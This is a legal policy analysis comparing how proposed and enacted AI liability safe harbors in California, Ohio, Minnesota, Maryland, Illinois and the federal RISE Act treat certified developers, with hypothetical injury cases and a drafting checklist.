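Legislators who want to protect certified developers have to decide how much protection a certificate should give. A protection's label is a poor guide to its strength. Bills in California and Ohio have both offered developers a "rebuttable presumption," but good evidence of carelessness would overcome only California's. Drafters can compare protections better by asking who must prove what, how strong the proof must be, and what conduct defeats the protection.

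A hypothetical case shows the differences. A certified chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he dies. His widow sues the developer, and a former employee testifies that the company skipped a test for dangerous medical advice to meet a release date. Assume that skipping the test was careless but not reckless, meaning the company did not consciously disregard a serious risk.

### Two kinds of presumption

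Sections 600 to 607 of California's Evidence Code, in Justia's *2009 California Evidence Code* (2009), contain the state's general rules on presumptions. Under section 600, a presumption is an assumption that the court must make once a party has established some other fact, and it is not evidence. A rebuttable presumption lasts until the other side does enough to remove it.

The evidence needed to overcome a presumption depends on which kind it is. A presumption affecting the burden of producing evidence ends once the opponent introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The jury then decides the question "without regard to the presumption," wording that Public.law's *Evidence Code section 604* showed as still current in July 2026. California presumes, for example, that a correctly addressed letter reached its destination. If the addressee testifies that it never came, the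 presumption ends and the jury decides whom to believe.

A presumption affecting the burden of proof is harder to rebut. Under section 606, the opponent has to prove that the presumed fact is false, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The presumption of carelessness in Casemine's *Cal. Evidence Code § 669* (2016) is an example. A driver who breaks a traffic law and causes the sort of injury the law exists to prevent has to prove that he was careful.

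Sections 603 and 605 sort presumptions by purpose. A bursting presumption is meant only to help the court decide the case in front of it, while a burden-shifting presumption carries out a wider public policy. Public.law's *Evidence Code section 605* lists the validity of marriage and the stability of property titles among its examples. Under section 660, also available from Justia, any presumption that carries out such a policy shifts the burden, even if the legislature never classified it.

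A court could find reasons to put a certification presumption in either group. The March 2025 version of SB 813 (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025) included a finding that reducing litigation risk encourages investment and innovation. Because that policy extends well beyond a single lawsuit, a developer could cite such a finding to argue for the stronger kind of presumption. A drafter can prevent this dispute by naming the intended kind in the bill.

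### How little a presumption of care changes

In spring 2025, SB 813's author agreed to replace the bill's original defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised due care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

A plaintiff who claims negligence needs that evidence anyway. California already requires the party who alleges a lack of care to prove it (Justia's *Section 521*, 2025), and the party with the burden of proof also has to produce evidence first (Justia's section 550). Without a safe harbor, the widow would need something like the employee's testimony to get her case to a jury, and the jury would have to find it more likely than not that the developer was careless. Under the amendment, the court would assume that the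 developer was careful until the employee testified, and the jury would then apply the same standard. If the widow had no evidence of carelessness, she would lose with or without the bill.

The stronger kind of presumption would add nothing here either. Section 606 would require the widow to prove carelessness, which she already has to do. The presumption against the lawbreaking driver matters because it moves the burden of proof from the injured person to the driver. A presumption in favor of certified developers would leave that burden on the injured person.

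A presumption of care used to be stronger in California because it counted as evidence, which jurors could weigh against the other side's witnesses. In a case where a woman did not remember an accident and her side wanted the jury to hear about the presumption, the California Courts of Appeal (1968) observed that it was no longer evidence under the new Evidence Code, so a judge could not give that instruction at a retrial. A certified developer would not be able to get the instruction either. It could still show the jury its certificate, and jurors could draw reasonable inferences from it, as they can under existing law.

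The amendment might have made some difference before trial. A California defendant that asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, must first show that the plaintiff lacks a necessary part of her case. A certificate could make this easier to show. The widow would then have to respond with evidence, perhaps before she had obtained the developer's files or found the former employee.

The amendment also left open whether a malfunction alone, such as the chatbot's messages to the widow's husband, would rebut the presumption. It let judges decide which evidence counted as contrary but gave them no test. They might have used the test in section 604 and asked whether a jury could reasonably infer carelessness from the messages, or they might have weighed the evidence themselves, which is normally the jury's job. A drafter could supply the test by requiring "evidence sufficient to support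 a finding of negligence."

California Senate Appropriations Committee staff, reviewing the amended bill's cost, warned that it could make court proceedings more complex, and an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500. They also thought the presumption might encourage more people to bring claims. This second concern is hard to follow, because the presumption could only help defendants. Disputes over what counts as contrary evidence would certainly take up court time, though.

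Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The law the governor signed in September 2026 has a weaker rule. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That rule is close to what a developer could already expect in a negligence case. It could matter more in strict liability cases, where defendants have had to argue over whether a jury may hear about compliance with industry standards. It may also help plaintiffs, because the problems an audit found can be relevant.

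### When the presumption concerns the product

In California, proof of care does not defeat a strict liability design claim, so a presumption of care would not help a developer against one. Plaintiffs' lawyers would therefore have good reason to add a design claim to every suit against a certified developer.

A presumption that the product was not defective would apply to that claim, but its effect would depend on the kind of presumption. Under the second test in *Barker*, the manufacturer has to prove that its design was justified. A burden-shifting presumption would reverse this and make the plaintiff prove that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A bursting presumption would only require her to produce some evidence of a defect, and the manufacturer would probably then have to prove that its design was justified, as before.

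The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) would create a new right to sue over dangerous or defective AI systems, but courts would presume that a system was neither if its developer met certain conditions. The bill has no certifier, so the developer itself would have to show that it had tested and audited the system in line with industry best practices, mitigated foreseeable risks to the extent possible, and disclosed those risks to deployers and consumers. If minors were likely to use the system, the developer would also have to show that it had considered and mitigated the risks to them.

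This presumption would be expensive to earn and would not add much. Mitigating risks "to the extent possible" is more than negligence law usually demands, so a developer that could prove it would probably have won anyway. The new claim is also closer to negligence than its product liability title suggests. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that it knew or should have known of the defect, and that a practical alternative design existed. (The bill also requires her to prove that the developer accounted for foreseeable uses of the product. That is probably a drafting mistake, since it would help the developer.)

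HB 712 has no rule for rebutting the presumption. Maryland's general evidence rule would probably require the plaintiff to produce evidence of a defect, which she would need for her claim anyway. She could also avoid the presumption by bringing a common-law claim, because the bill preserves those claims. But she might prefer the new claim the bill creates, because her own carelessness would only reduce her damages, while under Maryland's common law it can defeat a negligence claim.

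### SB 813's original defense

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have made certification an affirmative defense to liability for personal injury and property damage. Section 500 of the California Evidence Code requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense (Justia, *2007 California Evidence Code Article 1. General*, 2007), so the burden would have been on the defendant. But the defendant would only have had to prove that the system was certified when the injury happened, and a dated document would normally be enough. It would not have had to show that it had been careful, or that the certifier had looked for the hazard that injured the plaintiff.

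Because this was a defense to liability in general, it would have defeated strict liability claims as well as negligence claims. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct, so the widow would have lost even if she had proved recklessness. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the protection "near total immunity," which seems a fair description.

Opponents of the bill, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its defense unless it had meant to hit the plane, even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

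The bill also had no separate exception for a developer that lied to obtain its certificate. A plaintiff could argue that the lie was intentional misconduct, but the developer could answer that she was suing over the injury, which it had not intended. An inspection-based safe harbor should settle that question expressly, since a certificate based on false information is not evidence of safety.

### Ohio's list of misconduct

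The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, introduced in December 2025, does deal with lies to the certifier. If a certifier has verified a system for the risk that led to the injury, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption only by proving two things by clear and convincing evidence. One is that the defendant did something on the following list, and the other is that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to count in law:

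- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- obtained verification through material misrepresentations or omissions;
- failed to keep to what it had told the certifier;
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification;
- failed to disclose new risks, known weaknesses in its safeguards, or other required information to the certifier;
- failed to make a correction that the certifier had ordered.

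*H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff, describes the rule in the same way. Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, whose work influenced Dean Ball's proposal, testified for the bill in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*).

Because ordinary negligence is not on the list, the presumption would defeat the widow's claim even if she proved that skipping the test was careless and caused her husband's death.

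Calling the presumption in Ohio's bill "rebuttable" is misleading. A party can normally rebut a presumption by disproving the presumed fact. For example, California presumes that the legal owner of a property is also its full beneficial owner, but clear and convincing proof of a different owner rebuts that presumption (section 662, Justia edition). Ohio's bill also requires clear and convincing proof, but a plaintiff cannot rebut its presumption that the defendant is not liable by proving every element of liability. She must instead prove one of six exceptions, so in practice the protection is an immunity with exceptions.

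Some of the exceptions could cover more than they first seem to. If the developer had told the certifier that it would run the medical test on every new version, skipping the test would break that commitment, whether or not the company was reckless. A demanding certifier could even make reasonable care an express condition of verification. The widow's rights would then depend on documents the developer and certifier had written between themselves, and developers would have a reason to prefer certifiers that asked for few commitments.

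She would also need to see those documents. HB 628 requires certifiers to keep the material behind their annual reports for ten years, but has no similar rule for the file on each verification. A nearly identical bill in Minnesota covers both.

Causation could be hard to prove even when the misconduct is clear. Suppose the developer had discovered the dangerous advice after certification and had not told the certifier. That failure is on the list, but the widow would have to prove that it led to her husband's death. She would need strong evidence that the certifier would have ordered a correction and that the developer would have made it in time. In an ordinary negligence suit, she could prove that the developer should have fixed a fault it knew about, without having to show what the certifier would have done.

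Ohio courts describe clear and convincing evidence as proof that produces a firm belief or conviction. They do not attach a percentage to it, but a jury about 60 percent sure that the developer had misled its certifier would find for the plaintiff under the preponderance standard and probably against her under the clear and convincing standard. Federal judges also apply the higher standard when deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to go to a jury, so some of these cases would end before trial.

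Ohio's approach is defensible. If any evidence of carelessness could defeat the protection, as under SB 813's amendment, a certified developer would still face a full trial in most serious cases and would gain little from certification. Most items on Ohio's list concern the developer's dealings with its certifier, which leave records, so they may be easier to judge than whether a company's overall approach to safety was reasonable. The list also gives developers a strong reason to be honest with certifiers. Because these advantages come from having a list, legislators could keep it and let plaintiffs prove the misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence.

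### Minnesota's missing rule

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) has almost the same conditions as Ohio's bill and creates the same presumption against liability. The section's title includes the words "rebuttable presumption," but its text has no list of misconduct, no standard of proof and no other instruction on how to rebut the presumption. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on March 23, 2026, according to track.mn's *SF4636* (2026).

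A court would probably begin with Minnesota's general evidence rule, under which a presumption requires the opposing party to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of proof. The widow could then rebut the presumption with the evidence of negligence and causation that she already needed, so the certificate would have almost no effect.

The developer would object that this reading makes the section pointless, and courts do try to avoid such readings. It could also cite the title, which begins with "limited liability," although Minnesota law generally treats section headings as catchwords and not as part of the statute. Since liability is a legal conclusion and not a fact, it is unclear what the evidence would have to disprove. Each side would have a serious argument, and the first certified developer to be sued would have to pay to litigate the question unless the legislature added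 a sentence to the bill that settled it.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Two other bills offer immunity to developers that publish safety information, without requiring a certificate. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior. It would also have to give professionals clear information about the known ways the product fails.

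The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer could also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails, but only if the missing update caused the injury. Causation may be easier to prove here than under the equivalent rule in Ohio. A doctor can testify that she would not have relied on the product if she had known about the fault, while a plaintiff in Ohio may have to prove what a certifier would have decided.

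Negligence alone would not defeat the immunity. The bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee. Foreseeable harm is the usual basis for a negligence claim, so the immunity covers the cases an injured client would otherwise have the best chance of winning.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect developers of the largest models from liability for mass casualties and other very large losses. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its test results. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

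Illinois requires less disclosure than the RISE Act. The protocol must include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and it does not have to meet any minimum level of safety. The developer may redact proprietary information, whereas under the RISE Act it may redact a model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety and must explain each redaction in writing. Illinois also excuses a developer from publishing the documents for a new model if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated.

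Read literally, a careless cross-reference in the Illinois bill could protect even a reckless developer. Subsection (a) contains both the publication requirements and the condition that the developer was not reckless. Subsection (b) treats a developer with a similar safety protocol as having complied with subsection (a) if it accepts certain European Union rules or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. A court would probably reject the literal reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out by referring only to the publication requirements. The bill did not pass before its May 2026 deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

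Neither bill clearly assigns the burden of proof on recklessness. Defendants usually have to prove their defenses, so the developer would have to prove that it had published the required documents. Both bills also describe the absence of recklessness as a condition of protection, which suggests that the developer might have to prove that too. The standard of proof would probably be a preponderance of the evidence. A plaintiff with moderately strong proof of recklessness could therefore do better against a federal "immunity" than against Ohio's "rebuttable presumption."

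Disclosure also helps plaintiffs, who can read the published documents before deciding whether to sue. But no independent body has to check the documents or the product. A good certifier would do that, though its findings might stay private.

### The forms compared

The table lists the protections roughly from weakest to strongest. Minnesota's place in that order is uncertain, and the two disclosure bills cover different injuries from the others.

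| Bill | Who must prove what | How strong the proof must be | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as enacted in 2026 | The plaintiff proves her claim; an audit is relevant evidence | Preponderance | The bill gives no protection beyond the use of the audit as evidence |
| California SB 813, spring 2025 amendment | The developer proves certification; the plaintiff introduces contrary evidence and then proves her claim | Admissible evidence that the court finds contrary; preponderance for the claim | Evidence of ordinary negligence |
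| Maryland HB 712 | The developer proves testing, mitigation and disclosure; the plaintiff proves her claim | No standard for rebuttal; preponderance for the claim | No rule in the bill; probably evidence of a defect |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | The defendant proves verification for the relevant risk; the plaintiff rebuts the presumption | No standard in the bill | No rule in the bill |
| Federal RISE Act | The developer probably proves disclosure; the burden on recklessness is unclear | No standard in the bill; probably preponderance | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a missing update that causes the injury |
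| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer probably proves publication; the burden on recklessness is unclear | No standard in the bill; probably preponderance | Intentional or reckless conduct, or failure to meet the publication rules |
| Ohio HB 628 | The defendant proves verification for the relevant risk; the plaintiff proves listed misconduct and causation | Clear and convincing evidence for both | Six kinds of misconduct, not including ordinary negligence |
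| California SB 813, March 2025 | The defendant proves certification | Preponderance | Intentional misconduct only |

The widow could win with her evidence of ordinary negligence under either later version of SB 813 or under Maryland's bill, and she would probably have a chance in Minnesota. She would lose under Ohio's bill unless skipping the test also broke a commitment to the certifier, and under the March 2025 version of SB 813 whatever the developer had promised.

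A drafter could also choose a protection in the wide gap between these groups. For example, a bill could let plaintiffs recover for ordinary negligence but require clear and convincing evidence of it when the developer held a certificate. The widow could still win if she had company emails that confirmed the skipped test and its dangers, but she would probably lose if her case depended on one disputed witness. Ball's proposal, which withdraws the protection in cases of gross negligence, is another intermediate form.

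### Limits on damages

A legislature could also leave the rules of liability alone and limit what a certified developer has to pay. A cap usually applies to noneconomic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain or the loss of a companion. If a jury awarded the widow $1 million for lost income and $4 million for the loss of her husband's companionship, a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages would leave her with $1.5 million. She would not have to prove more than she does now. But a cap reduces compensation most for families whose losses are mainly noneconomic, such as the parents of a young child. Maryland's HB 712 has a much narrower cap. It limits the civil penalty that the attorney general can obtain in cases of injury or death and does not reduce victims' compensation.

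A bar on punitive damages would take less from most plaintiffs, because they could still recover full compensation. Its value to developers would vary by state. California allows punitive damages in ordinary injury cases only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so a bar with an exception for intentional misconduct would change little there. It would protect developers more in states where juries can award punitive damages for recklessness or gross negligence.

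## Choosing which defendants, injuries and dates are covered

A bill that offers only weak protection can define its coverage fairly loosely. SB 813, as California's governor signed it in 2026, makes an audit relevant evidence in a suit over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system. The text on GovBuddy does not specify how recent the audit must be, or whether it must have examined the danger that caused the harm. These omissions matter little, because jurors can discount an old or irrelevant audit. Under a stronger protection, jurors can't make that judgment, so the bill itself has to specify whom a certificate protects, against which claims, and when.

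### Defendants

Under the first version of SB 813, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), any defendant in an injury or property damage suit could use the defense if the AI system "was certified by an MRO at the time of the plaintiff's injuries." The bill tied the defense to the system's certification and did not name who was protected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the staff analysis of that version, concluded that it protected negligent developers, deployers and even end users. The pedestrian's family therefore could not have recovered from the company that ran the self-driving fleet.

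Legislators may want to protect deployers to reward sensible decisions, such as a hospital's choice of a certified system over an uncertified one. But the certifier has examined the system and may know nothing about how the hospital trains its staff or responds to errors. Committee staff also thought the defense would discourage deployers from looking for dangers, because only intentional misconduct would defeat it and a company cannot intend a harm it doesn't know about.

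The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) shows that the spring 2025 amendment applied only in suits against a developer. Under that version, the family could have sued the fleet company for ordinary negligence. If the fleet company had to pay, it might try to recover some of the money from the developer under their contract or the rules for sharing a loss between defendants. A bill that protects only developers should specify whether it blocks those claims. If it blocks them, the deployer may end up paying for both companies' mistakes; otherwise, the developer has less protection than it may expect.

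SB 813 defined a developer as someone who develops an AI model or application, which includes a company that builds a therapy app on another company's model. It is unclear whether the app's developer could rely on a certificate issued only for the model. The RISE Act, the disclosure bill in the U.S. Senate, goes further and counts a company as a developer if it sells an AI product under its own brand, even if someone else built the product. Many such resellers would ordinarily count as deployers.

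Ohio's HB 628 also doesn't specify who the defendant must be, and a fiscal note from the Ohio Legislative Service Commission confirms that the presumption covers deployers as well as developers. This causes trouble when the developer has lied to the certifier, because the bill withdraws protection if "the defendant" misled the certifier. If the family sued the fleet company, the company could argue that the developer told the lie and keep its own protection.

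The company may well have relied on the certificate in good faith. But a certificate based on a lie is not evidence that the vehicles were safe or that the company ran its fleet carefully, and even an honest certificate would not be evidence of the latter. A fairer rule might let an innocent deployer argue that it acted reasonably in choosing the system, while leaving it liable for what it did afterward.

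### Injuries

The March 2025 version of SB 813 covered all claims for personal injury and property damage, regardless of what the certifier had examined. Certifiers' plans had to address certain risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. A certifier could tailor its plan to one part of the AI market, but committee staff noticed that nothing limited its certificates to that part. The widow whose husband stopped taking his heart medicine might therefore have lost her claim because a certifier that specialized in biological weapons risks had approved the chatbot.

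The defense would also have overridden rights that other laws create. Staff gave the example of a companion chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves. SB 243 would let a victim's family sue, but a certificate would have defeated that claim. Ball's proposal avoids the problem because it does not affect claims under statutes.

Under Ohio's bill, the presumption applies only if the injury "arose from a risk" that the certifier was licensed to verify and had verified for that system. If the license or the certifier's work covered only cyberattacks, the widow could sue as if there were no certificate. If the license names a market segment, the system must also belong to it. Ohio's is the best coverage rule in these bills because it protects developers only for dangers that someone has checked.

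What the rule covers depends on how broadly the license describes each risk. A description such as "harmful advice" would cover the widow's case, but "advice that helps users make weapons" would not, so developers would have reason to prefer certifiers that describe risks broadly. Some injuries arise from two risks at once. If a hacker broke into a hospital's AI system and changed a patient's dose, the parties could argue over whether the injury arose from poor security or from poor medical safeguards. The plaintiff might not know which risks to argue about, because the certifier's annual report must list the systems it has verified but need not say which risks it verified each one for.

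Ball would limit the safe harbor to harm caused by other people's misuse, but he does not define misuse. If a developer's terms of use prohibited medical questions, it could argue that the widow's husband had misused the chatbot by asking one. A bill could prevent that argument by defining misuse as a user's deliberate attempt to break the law or harm someone.

Even Ball does not apply the limit consistently. On his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a reader asked about a certified startup whose financial agent cheats elderly clients out of millions of dollars. Ball replied that the answer would depend most on whether the startup had run the agent itself or sold it to other companies, such as wealth managers. But a wealth manager that uses the agent as directed has not misused it. If the developer is protected in that case, the proposal also covers customers' ordinary use, which is a much larger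 category than misuse.

In the same discussion, Ball limited the proposal to digital goods and suggested that normal liability would probably work for self-driving cars and robots. The paper, however, raises the possibility of a dedicated certifier for robotics. The California and Ohio bills don't exempt hardware, since they cover AI systems that influence "physical or virtual environments."

### Why protect only the largest harms?

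SB 3444, the disclosure bill in the Illinois General Assembly, protects developers only from liability for "critical harms." These involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A hacker's use of a model to shut down a power grid would meet neither condition, so the bill would not protect the developer even if hundreds of people died.

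OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that such approaches focus on reducing serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Another OpenAI employee testified that consistent rules were better than a patchwork of state requirements. These are reasons to aim safety rules at catastrophes, but neither is a reason for the victims of a catastrophe to lose their claims.

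Insolvency is a better explanation. If the threat of liability does little to make a developer careful when it could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, the state gives up little deterrence and gets published safety information in return. But the largest developers could pay far more than $1 billion. The developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in assets, could compensate every victim of a $1 billion disaster, yet this bill would let it pay nothing.

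Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objected that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about these risks. Nuclear accident law also has special rules for catastrophes, but it makes companies strictly liable and pays victims from industry insurance pools. Weil added that nuclear plant regulations are based on a fairly clear understanding of how to prevent disasters, which does not yet exist for AI. The Illinois bill included neither a fund for victims nor comparable regulation. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, conceded in April 2026 that a final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

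The threshold could let a developer owe less for a deadlier accident. If a developer owed $10 million for each death, an accident that killed 99 people would cost it $990 million, but one that killed 100 would cost it nothing. The definition also does not require all the victims to come from one incident. A developer facing 100 separate suicide cases might argue that together they amounted to a critical harm, if a person who encouraged suicide would be committing a crime. The argument might fail, but adding the words "in a single incident" would rule it out.

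### Ball's softer version for larger harms

Ball suggests the opposite approach, in which protection weakens as the harm grows. The full safe harbor could apply only to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage, or fewer than a set number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer would get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection at all. Since that presumption leaves most plaintiffs with nearly the same case they would have had without it, victims of a disaster would keep most of their rights, and people injured one at a time would lose the most.

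Courts normally measure damage at the end of a case, but here someone would have to measure it before the court knew which rule applied. Ball would have the statute name a neutral third party to do this. Counting deaths is easier, but some victims may die months after the first families sue. The protection should also phase out gradually. If it disappeared at $500 million, a developer would owe nothing for $499 million of damage and might owe the full amount for $501 million, so both sides would spend heavily arguing over the total.

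Ball has doubts about the idea, arguing in the newsletter discussion that a catastrophe would ruin every developer except the biggest technology companies, and that businesses tend to ignore risks they could not survive. This argument is fair for epidemics and trillion-dollar losses but weaker for a $600 million accident, which a large developer could survive and would want to avoid.

### Dates

Both 2025 versions of SB 813, like Ohio's bill, made protection depend on whether the system was certified on the date of the injury, regardless of when the carelessness happened. A developer that carelessly released a chatbot in January and got a certificate in June would have protection for a death in July.

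Injuries that develop slowly can be hard to date. Suppose the widow's husband stopped taking his medicine in May on the system's advice, the certifier withdrew the certificate in June, and he died in July. The parties could dispute whether his injury happened in May or July. A drafter could require a valid certificate both when the system gave the advice and when the harm occurred.

An updated model may behave differently from the one the certifier tested. The March version of SB 813 required certifiers to specify in their plans which updates would need a new certificate, and the attorney general could not modify those plans. In Ohio, certifiers must propose rules for disclosing material changes, including changes from further training, but an update does not automatically end a verification. Illinois exempts a new model if it has no foreseeable material difference from one the developer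 actually evaluated. Developers judge for themselves whether a model qualifies, but because the comparison is always with an evaluated model, many small changes could still add up to a material difference.

The RISE Act relies instead on its 30-day deadline for updating published documents. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its product misreads the dose of a drug, but publishes nothing. A doctor relying on the product then harms one patient on June 20 and another on July 10. Only the second patient can use the missed deadline to defeat the immunity. The first could cite the bill's separate requirement to give professionals clear information about known failures, but the developer would reply that the specific 30-day rule controls. A drafter could require developers to warn users of dangerous faults immediately and allow 30 days for the full documents.

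Certifiers will also miss some dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems in different settings, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Under the March version of SB 813, if a new danger appeared, a certificate kept its full effect until the certifier withdrew it. The bill required certifiers to have an approach for getting information about new risks from developers, but a developer that withheld this information could still use the defense.

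Withdrawing a certificate takes time. A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity illustrates this with the example of an armed drone that brings down a passenger plane. When the plane crashes, the attorney general has taken steps to remove the certifier's designation because it failed to meet its legal requirements, and the certifier has begun to decertify the developer for violating its safety guidelines. Neither process has finished, so the certificate is still valid and the developer keeps its defense.

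The example is extreme, but the coalition reads the bill correctly, and the bill would treat a faulty medical chatbot the same way. The bill also did not say whether certificates would remain valid after the attorney general removed the designation of the certifier that issued them.

Ohio's bill could create an even longer delay. A certifier can change its requirements as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change. After a rejection, the certifier has another 30 days to revise its plan and decide whether it must reassess the systems it approved. A system that passed under standards the state considers inadequate could therefore keep its protection for about seven months, or longer if it needs reassessment. If a verified system causes a material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent, the attorney general must also revoke the certifier's license,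 but revocation would come too late to help the person already injured. The certifier may also get a chance to fix the problem before it loses its license.

A bill could suspend protection on the day the certifier sends a formal notice of decertification, and restore it if the developer is cleared. But certifiers might hesitate to send a notice that could do such serious harm to a paying client. Ball's alternative is to make a developer retroactively liable for a harm that was bad enough for it to lose its certificate. This would help the families in the drone example, but only if the certifier completed the decertification. It would be safer to let a court decide whether the certifier had grounds to withdraw the certificate before the injury, though developers would be less certain of their protection.

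### Losing the protection

Ohio's list of misconduct is the most complete, but it helps a plaintiff only if she can find out what the developer did. A failure to follow a corrective order is probably the easiest to discover, because certifiers must report every year on the corrections they ordered and whether developers and deployers made them. The state's advisory council publishes redacted versions of these reports. But a certifier can remove anything it believes in good faith to be "competitively sensitive," and it need not explain what it removed. California's 2026 law is better on this point because it requires certifiers to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows and to keep the original information for five years.

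Evidence that a developer hid new risks is mostly inside the company, in test results, user complaints and incident logs. A plaintiff may learn of it from a former employee or from someone else's lawsuit. Ohio's rule covers "newly identified risks" and "known shortcomings," so a developer that avoids looking for problems has nothing to disclose. A drafter could fix this by also covering risks that a reasonable developer would have identified.

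To prove that the developer misled the certifier, a plaintiff needs to compare what the developer knew with what it told the certifier, and neither is likely to be public. She can usually demand the relevant records only after her case survives a motion to dismiss. The developer may also argue that she is alleging fraud, which court rules generally require plaintiffs to describe in detail. The simplest remedy would be to give her access to the certifier's file as soon as a defendant relies on the certificate.

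The March version of SB 813 required certifiers to keep their documents for ten years, which is long enough for most adults to sue while the documents still exist. But many states allow an injured child to wait until adulthood to sue, and by then the certifier could have destroyed the documents if the child was injured at age five.

Under the RISE Act, a plaintiff can start by comparing the dates of public documents with the product's release dates. She would still need the company's records to show when it discovered a fault. The Illinois bill prohibits false statements to the attorney general about a federal testing agreement but does not say whether a developer loses immunity for making such a statement.

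### A drafting checklist

- Name the protected defendants. Say whether resellers and companies that build on a certified model qualify, and whether a deployer that has paid damages can recover some of the money from the developer.
- Require each certificate to identify the system's version and the specific risks the certifier examined, publish that information, and protect defendants only against injuries from those risks.
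- If the protection covers only misuse, define misuse by the user's intent and not by the developer's terms of use.
- List the statutes whose claims survive, and state whether the bill covers hardware.
- If the size of the harm matters, apply the threshold to a single incident, name who will measure the damage before trial, and phase the change in gradually.
- Require a valid certificate both when the system acted and when the injury occurred.
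- Specify which updates end a certificate, and require immediate warnings about dangerous faults.
- Suspend protection when the certifier gives formal notice of decertification, and say what happens to existing certificates if the certifier loses its license.
- Cancel a certificate that the developer obtained by deception, and decide separately what protection an innocent deployer keeps.
- Withdraw protection from a developer that failed to disclose risks it knew about or should have found.
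- Give the plaintiff the certifier's file once a defendant relies on the certificate, and require the certifier to keep it until the time limit for lawsuits has passed, including lawsuits by people injured as children.

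## Working out what an injured person loses under each design

A safe harbor can deprive an injured person of compensation by making her lose a case she would otherwise have won, or by making the case so unpromising that no lawyer will bring it. A case that is never brought leaves no court record, so a legislature can easily overlook that loss.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 describes two hypothetical deaths, one of a pedestrian hit by a certified self-driving vehicle and the other of a user whom a certified companion chatbot encouraged to kill himself. If the certificate blocked their families' claims, the state could still revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not compensate anyone.

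### The lawyer's first assessment

Suppose the pedestrian's family wants to bring a wrongful-death claim against the developer. Few families can pay a lawyer by the hour for years, so they would look for one who charges a contingency fee, which is a share of the damages if the claim succeeds and nothing if it fails. Assume the lawyer also bears the costs, including expert witnesses and the value of the firm's own time. A lawyer who wants to stay in business will take the case only if the expected fee exceeds the expected costs.

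These figures are illustrative. The damages are $5 million and the lawyer's fee is 40 percent, so a win pays the lawyer $2 million and the family $3 million. With no safe harbor, the claim has a 40 percent chance of winning and costs the lawyer $600,000 to bring. The lawyer's expected fee is $800,000, which leaves an expected profit of $200,000, and the family's expected recovery is $1.2 million.

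To judge how a safe harbor changes these numbers, the lawyer has to think through the whole lawsuit before agreeing to start it.

### Pleading and discovery

A certificate usually makes little difference when the developer moves to dismiss the family's complaint, because that motion tests only the family's allegations. But under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer could have produced its certificate within weeks and ended almost any claim. Under Ohio's HB 628, the developer would probably argue that the complaint must allege a type of misconduct listed in the bill, which a bereaved family can rarely do before discovery.

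The chatbot user's family starts with better evidence because his conversations may still be on his phone. But those conversations show only what the chatbot wrote, and both families would need discovery to learn what the developer knew.

A lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida shows how much work it can take to get evidence from a developer. A car running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. Tesla said it did not have crucial data about the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court the data had been on its own servers all along.

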